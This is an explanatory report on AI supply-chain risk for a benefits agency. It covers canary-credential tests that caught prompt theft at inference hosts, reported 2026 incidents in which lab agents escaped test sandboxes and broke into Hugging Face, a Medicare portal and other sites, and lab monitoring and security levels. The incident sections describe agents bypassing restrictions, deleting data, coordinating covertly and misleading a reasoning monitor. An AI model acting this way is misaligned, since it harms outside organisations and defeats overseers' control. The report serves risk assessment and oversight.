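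The team also mapped the companies that each prompt passed through. It included a link to an image, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address. It also sent slightly faulty requests, which returned error messages that each company along the way had wrapped in its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. A customer on one of those routes probably couldn't list everyone who could read its prompts.

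Dragos planted bait credentials in AI prompts and found attackers stealing prompts from at least three hosting companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. The earliest theft dates from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. The bait keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

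Some of those keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies considers this the most important detail for buyers, because such copying would happen before any retention setting took effect. That reading is sensible, but it remains an inference.

Other prompts leaked without any break-in. An inference marketplace sends each request to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and a seller who turns on logging can keep the requests they receive. Dragos found sellers who did this and tried to use what they had read. One person, on a home broadband line in France, manually tried to log in with passwords from two prompts. Dragos also found that a router, a service that forwards requests to many providers, was quietly sending some of its traffic to the marketplace. Its operator told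 Dragos that this had stopped.

The experiment also found that a Chinese lab's systems opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models from July to October, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero data retention. The same thing happened with prompts sent to American hosts that resold the lab's models. KBY Technologies reported that somebody posted one of the secret links in a workplace chat in China 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and that people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai.

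### What the providers disclosed

On November 22 the router OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers from its platform and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) also reported that the company had notified everyone who might be affected and that the tests had found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

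It isn't clear which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* named Together AI, Phala and Novita, both drawing on the same BleepingComputer report. OpenRouter's announcement links to security notices from those three companies but doesn't identify them as the ones removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed providers.

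The notices are more useful because they describe different ways to lose control of a prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises another notice, from the Chinese lab MiniMax. The table also includes NEAR AI, an inference provider that had a separate breach in November, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

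| Provider | What went wrong | Requests affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | From June and July 2026 | ENTER.CO |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running a DeepSeek model | From October 21 to 22, possibly until November 8 | ENTER.CO |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests on to MiniMax | From May 28 to November 11 | ENTER.CO |
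| MiniMax | Its security monitoring stored links from prompts and opened some of them | Some requests forwarded by other companies | *Data processing incidents* |
| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models | Those on one server on November 8 | The Block |

Dragos did not name the Chinese lab in its experiment, but Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, citing Ars Technica, identified it as MiniMax. If that is right, MiniMax's notice explains much of what Dragos saw. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and internet addresses, had since switched off the mechanism on the paths it had confirmed, and had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

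Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the whole link in the workplace chat had found it in storage. KBY Technologies infers from this that the lab had kept the full prompt, but the link could also have come from a security log that held only links.

Even by MiniMax's own account, links from zero-retention requests ended up in its logs. This is bad for customers because a link can be as sensitive as the text around it. Many offices share documents through private links that anyone who has them can open. If a caseworker's prompt included such a link to Dana's medical letter, a monitoring system that followed the link could read the letter, even though nobody had pasted its text into the prompt.

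### How much does the experiment prove?

The design is good at showing that somebody read a prompt. Each secret existed in one request, so anyone who used it must have got it from that request or from Dragos's own records. A leak at Dragos would probably have exposed keys from many providers, and would not easily explain why the thieves had every key from a few short periods at one host. To find out which reseller was responsible, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which secrets were used, according to UA.News.

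Dragos also concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts. This seems right, because the hosts processed Dragos's bait requests alongside ordinary ones, and an attacker who took every bait request had no obvious way to tell them from the rest. But Dragos could only see what happened to its own prompts, and there is no count of the customers affected.

A canary token also works only if the thief uses it. Criminals who want free computing will try an AWS key within hours. A foreign intelligence service looking for medical records might copy the same prompt and never touch the key, and the experiment would have missed that theft. The count of three compromised hosts is therefore a minimum. It can't be turned into a breach rate, because news accounts of the experiment don't report how many hosts Dragos tested or how it chose them. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted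 to AI exploited by strangers* rightly cautions that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

Dragos sells security software and services, including software supply-chain monitoring, so it benefits when customers worry about their suppliers. That is a reason to be careful with its more dramatic language, but not a good reason to doubt its main findings. OpenRouter had a strong incentive to reassure its customers, yet it removed providers, and several of the providers then admitted to leaks of their own.

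University of California researchers had already found something similar. They planted AWS credentials in requests to free AI routers, and 17 of the routers used them, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had left as bait. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) records that malicious routers also inserted harmful code into what they passed along. This is a risk for a benefits office too, because a router that can rewrite an answer can change the income figure it gives for Dana.

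### Did direct contracts with the labs leak?

None of the thefts in these accounts happened under a direct contract with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. News reports describe Dragos's targets as widely used AI services but name only a few, mostly routers, such as OpenRouter, and companies that host open-weight models, such as Novita and Atlas Cloud. Dragos has not named the three hosts where it found attackers, so a large company can't be completely ruled out.

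Moore recommends that organisations run models themselves where they can and otherwise deal directly with a major provider, which suggests that he trusts direct contracts more. But *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that large American providers also fetched planted links after a request in his tests. Such a fetch may come from an ordinary security scan and doesn't show that anyone stole the prompt, but it does show that the link was kept after the request ended.

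An agency that buys ChatGPT from OpenAI, or Claude through Amazon, is therefore not using the kind of service where the experiment is known to have caught thieves, but its software vendors might be. A company that builds a tool for reading pay stubs can save money by sending each request to the cheapest host, and the agency may not see which hosts it uses. If the company used a marketplace seller in France, the caseworker using the tool would have had no part in that choice, just as Notion's customers did not choose Fireworks.

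Prompts meant for a frontier lab's model may pass through a third party first. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) describes a network of more than 80,000 unofficial relays that pool accounts with American labs and sell access to people in China. The lab sees only the relay. The latest version of the most popular relay software can audit prompts, so an operator could plausibly read what customers send. Government staff have no good reason to use such a service, but an employee or contractor looking for cheap access to Claude could end up using one.

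Data can also pass from a Chinese lab to an American one. Anthropic reported that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Customers who thought their requests were staying with Moonshot may have been sending them to Anthropic.

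### Is zero data retention honoured?

Two of the three compromised hosts lost requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. The hosts may still have kept their promise, because an attacker can copy a prompt while the host is processing it, even if the host never stores it.

NEAR AI's breach shows that a stronger protection has the same limit. The company offers confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The Block reported that the attacker got in through the software running in that memory and could have seen confidential requests as the server processed them.

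The evidence from MiniMax and Novita gives more reason to doubt the promise itself. MiniMax's abuse monitoring stored links from requests whose senders had asked for no storage, though a provider may be able to check for abuse without retaining what it checks. For more than five months, a routing mistake at Novita sent requests to a company that its customers might not have chosen.

The setting is also weaker than it looks on a router. It tells OpenRouter to use only endpoints that qualify for zero retention, so the customer depends on OpenRouter having judged each provider correctly. By default, OpenRouter allows providers that may store data. Turning off training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints that lost their status only as a precaution, so the total does not show how many violated their retention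 commitments. The company is now adapting Dragos's method to run its own tests, and it requires providers to show that they comply before it restores the status.

None of this tests the zero-retention agreements that OpenAI or Anthropic sign with large customers. Each customer makes its agreement directly with the company that runs the model, which avoids the confusion of sending data through several intermediaries. But an outside test can catch a violation only if someone later uses the stored data. An agency could run such a test itself, for example by submitting details of an invented benefits applicant with a working phone number and waiting to see if anyone calls.

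Filtering secrets out of prompts before they are sent is cheaper, and Dragos recommends it, but it does little for a benefits office. Network Security Magazine notes that the filters recognise known key formats and miss sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. They would miss Dana's diagnosis because it is written in ordinary English. Her medical history also can't be cancelled after a leak, as a stolen key can.

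### Adding up the chain

Suppose five companies can read Dana's file: the maker of the caseworker's software, a router, an inference provider, its cloud host and a moderation contractor. Suppose also that each has an illustrative 2% chance of a breach in any given year, and that a breach at one doesn't change the chance of a breach at another.

Each company has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a breach, so the chance that all five do is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 9.6%, nearly five times the risk from a single company. If the agency keeps the same arrangement for five years, the chance rises to about 40%.

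A breach at one of these companies would not necessarily expose Dana's file. Mixpanel lost names and email addresses but no prompts, and Fireworks' attackers reached transcripts from only a small share of Notion's workspaces. The chance that Dana's file leaks should therefore be lower than 9.6%, which is the chance that at least one company in the chain has a breach.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that breaches are independent. Dragos found that secrets sent to two different hosts turned up together, almost immediately, on a single rented server. It concluded that one attacker had got into both hosts. Even if the cause was a supplier that both hosts used, the two thefts were connected. Companies also share software, as the LiteLLM attack showed, and details stolen from one company can help an attacker break into another.

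When companies share a weakness, their breaches are more likely to happen together. Suppose that each company's 2% risk consists of roughly a 1% risk of its own and a 1% risk from one component that all five use. The chance of at least one breach is then about 5.9%, compared with 9.6% if the risks were independent, because some of the breaches coincide. But the chance that two or more companies have a breach in the same year rises from 0.4% to 1.1%, and the chance that all five do rises from about three in a billion to 1%. The agency could drop the router and the moderation contractor to remove their separate risks, but a flaw in the shared component could still expose the file at all three remaining companies.

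## What do the 2026 intrusions by labs' own models show about their security?

Humans carried out the thefts described so far, though some of them used AI. In 2026 labs also found that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers during training and testing. Nobody has shown that these intrusions exposed any lab customers' prompts. They are still evidence about the labs' security, because controlling a model takes much the same measures as keeping out a thief. In both cases a lab has to isolate its sensitive systems, notice unusual activity, and tell the people affected when something goes wrong.

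Most of the known intrusions happened while a lab or an outside tester was measuring how well a model could attack software. In these tests the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own. It runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop its actions from affecting anything outside. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to see the most the model can do.

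### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

While searching for answers to a test in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the restrictions on their sandbox, reached the internet and took control of parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

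OpenAI had warnings for weeks before it stopped the tests. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not realise that agents were using the service to communicate. They repaired it and let the tests resume, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again. OpenAI stopped the tests after an alert on July 19. It told Hugging Face and the public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had itself announced the intrusion.

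The agents also moved further into OpenAI's own network. By July 19 they had administrator access to a cluster of research computers and had reached credentials for cloud services. OpenAI reports that the events did not affect customer data or its products, and it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. This part of the incident matters most to an agency with files at OpenAI, because software that nobody was directing controlled machines inside the lab for a time. The agents were looking for test answers, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have reached customers' prompts if they had tried.

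OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents. It reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI ran it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail, but it suggests that the main failure was not running the tool on these tests.

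### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models didn't have to escape from anything, because the outside partner that built the exercises had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no connection.

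The intrusions affected real outside organisations. Anthropic acknowledged in September that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model entered the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped once it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from the same point, the model usually carried on, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

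Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. It had covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, staff noticed another set in which the model had internet access. One of these, from January, showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine, and Claude found no further cases as serious as the four.

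Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it had confidently explained three incidents within days, and both the count and the explanation were wrong. An agency should expect similar errors in any notice it gets in the first week after a breach.

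### The British government's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in late July. It ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

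Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting runs is more useful than treating the actions as 19 independent failures in 122 attempts. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol happened in one run, which leaves nine runs with unsanctioned actions out of the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about one in five. This rate applies only to a hard exercise with the safeguards off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.

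AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI is a government tester with no product to sell, yet it made much the same mistake as the labs, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

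OpenAI has reported that its models also reached the public internet during tests by other outside evaluators. The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, by Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, also attributes hacks to models from Google DeepMind and Meta.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented intrusion into a government system happened in Australia. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has a website where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. On November 23 Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these documents to reconstruct the events, in Australian time.

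Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching spending on medicine for an internal test. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, got past its restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public material.

By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally. The team found it while reviewing billions of test and training runs.

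At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using a mailbox meant for public tip-offs. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody at the agency noticed the email that day.

**September 11.** Staff found it at 2:12 p.m., almost 36 hours after it arrived, during their daily check of the mailbox.

On September 14, after the weekend, the agency's security team began to check whether the weakness was real. Its security chief, Garrett McDonald, warned other technology executives, and analysts worked through the night.

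**September 15.** The team confirmed the weakness. The agency then informed the national cyber security centre, according to Information Age.

The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until September 19, nine days after OpenAI's email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced the intrusion in New York on September 24. The messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce it first.

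Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long, and the dates mostly support him. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the intrusion, and the Prime Minister's office heard on day 92. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the date in the United States. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 days, then knew for at least another 29 before telling the agency. It attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email.

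The remaining nine days were the government's responsibility. OpenAI made a slow response more likely by writing to a public mailbox, and Altman accepted, by Albanese's account, that the company's procedures were not good enough. But Gallagher conceded that her agency could manage the mailbox better. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. After the agency confirmed the weakness, the news took four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Those days would have mattered a good deal if an attacker had still been inside the system.

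### What the agent reached in Australia

According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way to regain access. Albanese called the portal's contents non-sensitive, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the Medicare system itself was not compromised. The portal does not hold individual patients' records, which is stronger reassurance that none were exposed than OpenAI's search of its own logs.

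The test file matters despite its small size because an intruder who can write to a server may be able to change the figures it publishes, which other people may rely on. Nobody has reported that the agent changed any statistics. But if a benefits office's case system had the same weakness, an agent might alter Dana's income without copying her file.

Ministers' early account of the other Australian websites also seems too reassuring. Marles said in September that the agent's contact with three of them, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to the timeline drawn from the tabled documents, the agent tried to get non-public medical data from the institute. The attempt failed, so Marles may have been right that only public information was involved, but trying to get restricted data is not normal use of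 a website.

### Australia's response

The government set up a taskforce under the Prime Minister's department to review how agencies handle incidents involving AI. The taskforce will also consider whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law needs to change. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, is helping with a separate forensic investigation. Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move from its ageing system to the government's main open-data site.

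The case has also strengthened the government's plan to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Ministers had already signalled national standards that might require AI companies to report when their models mistakenly hack someone. There is a good argument for putting that duty in law, because only a law would protect organisations that have never dealt with the lab. An agency can write a notification deadline into its contract with a lab, but the agent did not enter the Medicare portal under any such contract.

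### American government websites

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways during training and testing. They had visited two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and used public Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no access to accounts or non-public information at the SEC, which regulates financial markets, and no changes to its systems, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

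By then OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, about possible effects on their websites. It argues that a notice does not necessarily mean a security incident took place. This is fair, because most of the activity it had reviewed involved agents reading public pages to answer questions, which is not a break-in. But the Medicare intrusion also began with a routine research question. Each organisation needs to know whether an agent went past a restriction on its own site, and it can't learn that from a statement that most visits were harmless.

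Transluce, an independent research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but it could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI.

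Earlier that month, outsiders had also found activity by OpenAI's agents before the company disclosed it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported further finds a few days later in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

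Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen an internal probe. OpenAI replied that its legal team had not discouraged the investigation. Willison considers this denial quite narrow, and it doesn't address what other staff did. But he also thinks a cover-up would have made no sense, because the evidence was already on dozens of public websites. The resistance may have been about the cost and scale of the search, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it was.

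On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports. The Medicare case was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month and had emailed the agency six days earlier. Tom's Hardware explains that, for security reasons, the framework sets a slower disclosure process for cases affecting outsiders. It is sensible to give victims time to repair a weakness before the public hears of it, but the delay means that other governments may read last about the cases that matter most to them.

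### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

OpenAI expects its review to take months, so the list of incidents is probably incomplete. The table gives the timing of four cases whose dates are fairly clear.

| Where the models intruded | Start | Lab or tester noticed | Affected party heard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 10 | July 19 | July 21 | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | Information Age |
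| Systems that Claude Opus 4.6 entered | January | August | By September 9 | Anthropic |
| GitHub and some of its users | July 25 | July 28 | Before AISI published its report | AISI |

In the first three cases, the lab took longer to notice the intrusion than to notify the victim once it knew. The oldest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. Even a lab that reports promptly after discovering an intrusion can therefore notify the victim very late. The labs found the old cases only because they had kept transcripts of their tests, and they might not have transcripts for a customer with zero data retention.

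### What the labs changed

OpenAI paused part of its training while it strengthened its research systems, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It is building more isolated sandboxes and further restricting internet access. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in this kind of training. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses what went wrong in May, when one team saw a problem but the people with the power to stop it did not understand its importance.

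Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to keep the models off the internet by default, check that the environment is isolated before each test and monitor the agent throughout.

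Other changes at Anthropic affect customers' files more directly. In April, before any of the disclosures, it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. This makes it harder for people or programs to copy prompts out of those systems. Anthropic says the effort missed the tests, especially those run by outside partners.

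The Cathedral break-in in October came after most of this work and, by Anthropic's account, did not reach customers' messages or model weights. Although it is only one case, it is consistent with Anthropic having strengthened its most sensitive systems first and left weaker ones around them.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitoring tools would have caught its three main incidents. The tools that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. An agent's own explanation can mislead a monitor that relies on it, so a lab also needs independent records of what the agent did.

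Newer models behave better but are still unreliable. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the results may not carry over to real systems, but a 30% failure rate under test conditions is a strong reason to rely on isolating models rather than on their behaviour.

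### METR's reviews

Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of all four incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had not published findings from the investigation by late November. In October it published a separate review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

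In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also found several. The results show that OpenAI's monitoring still had gaps three months after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders look for them. They do not show that either lab's monitoring is poor, because skilled testers with three weeks and inside access will nearly always find something.

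### Do the intrusions make the labs bad custodians?

The intrusions were not leaks of customers' data. Neither case tested the barriers around stored prompts, because Anthropic's models were running in a partner's environment and the Medicare agent was on the internet. The models also lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the security test could fall more than a hundredfold under the standard ChatGPT setup. An agency that pastes a pay stub into ChatGPT is using that standard setup, not the one in the experiment that went wrong in July.

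But at least one intrusion began with an ordinary request rather than a test that told a model to attack something. OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent to look up spending figures, as an official might, and the agent bypassed a restriction it encountered. A similar agent with access to an agency's own systems could bypass restrictions between departments. Customers' safeguards should make that much less likely, though the Medicare case doesn't show by how much.

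When the same defence protects both a lab's tests and the records it holds, the intrusions are evidence about whether the lab can be trusted with those records. The Hugging Face incident is the most worrying in this respect because agents took control of machines inside OpenAI. Customer data seems to have been safe, but its safety had come to depend on the separation between research and customer systems, and OpenAI had not noticed this.

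Detection looks better elsewhere in the companies. OpenAI disclosed the theft of its employees' credentials within two days of the attack in May, and Anthropic noticed some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. The labs may monitor their office and customer systems more closely than they monitored their tests. Monitoring those systems would matter more to an agency, but the evidence comes from a few incidents and largely from the labs themselves.

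Anthropic's incidents are also evidence about how it supervises contractors. A partner left a connection open, and Anthropic did not check it. The same lapse could expose a customer's records if a contractor were handling them. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about an intrusion into a government website. It might tell a paying customer sooner, but an agency would be unwise to assume so.

Labs can't remove the risk by choosing not to release a dangerous model. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. A company may hold a government's files and also have such a model, even if no official ever uses it.

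## How strong is a lab's security, and who has checked it?

A benefits office that sends Dana Reyes's file to a lab can't inspect the lab's computers, so it has to rely on what the lab publishes, what outsiders have pieced together and the product's certificates. Most of the public evidence is about how well labs protect model weights, and less of it applies to her file than an official might assume.

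### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of a lab's security is a set of security levels (SLs) from RAND, an American research organisation. For a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI labs, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The methods range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Each level is the protection a system needs against one class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it.

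| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Outside security reviews, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
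| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection, eight independent layers |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes, and the same intelligence service could be behind both kinds of operation. SL4 covers operations of the kind a leading service can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few it cares about most. SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

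RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The standard gives labs a target, but it doesn't show that any lab has met it.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about the two lowest security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a scheme for certifying companies, so calling a lab "SL3" is an opinion rather than the result of an examination.

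### What the labs say and promise

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it expects to stop. It designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to keep non-state attackers from stealing model weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report, that report covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that can combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too. It can't know this for certain about its competitors, but a company has little reason to understate its own security.

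The same report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic, two-person approval for access, a list of permitted programs, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but the public version doesn't show the caveats or identify the six controls.

One episode in the report shows why a list of controls isn't enough. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who rate Claude's answers used the model without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people had this access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have caught, so nothing drew attention to the gap. Anthropic later searched the saved transcripts and found no worrying misuse.

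In the other episode, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

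Other labs have told the public less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's policy is a plan for raising security as models improve. It matches RAND's levels to particular model capabilities but doesn't disclose which level Google has reached. OpenAI's policy describes its security measures in detail for models with "High" capability but not for the more dangerous "Critical" ones. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

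Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each policy from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. Scores for measures to prevent model theft varied more than those for any other part of risk treatment.

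| Company | Score for measures against model theft | What the policy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | Nearly three pages of detail, with named encryption standards |
| Microsoft | 49% | Specific measures for high-risk models |
| Anthropic | 40% | Detail for ASL-2, only broad outcomes for ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | 40% | Detail for High capability, not for Critical |
| Meta | 10% | Very little |
| xAI | 0% | One general assurance |
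| Naver | 0% | No measures |

These scores measure what a company has committed to in writing, so they can understate the security of a lab with a vague policy or overstate that of a lab that ignores a detailed one. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the team assessed. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newer version, from February 2026, recommends that the industry protect itself against its own insiders, including chief executives, and names RAND's SL4.

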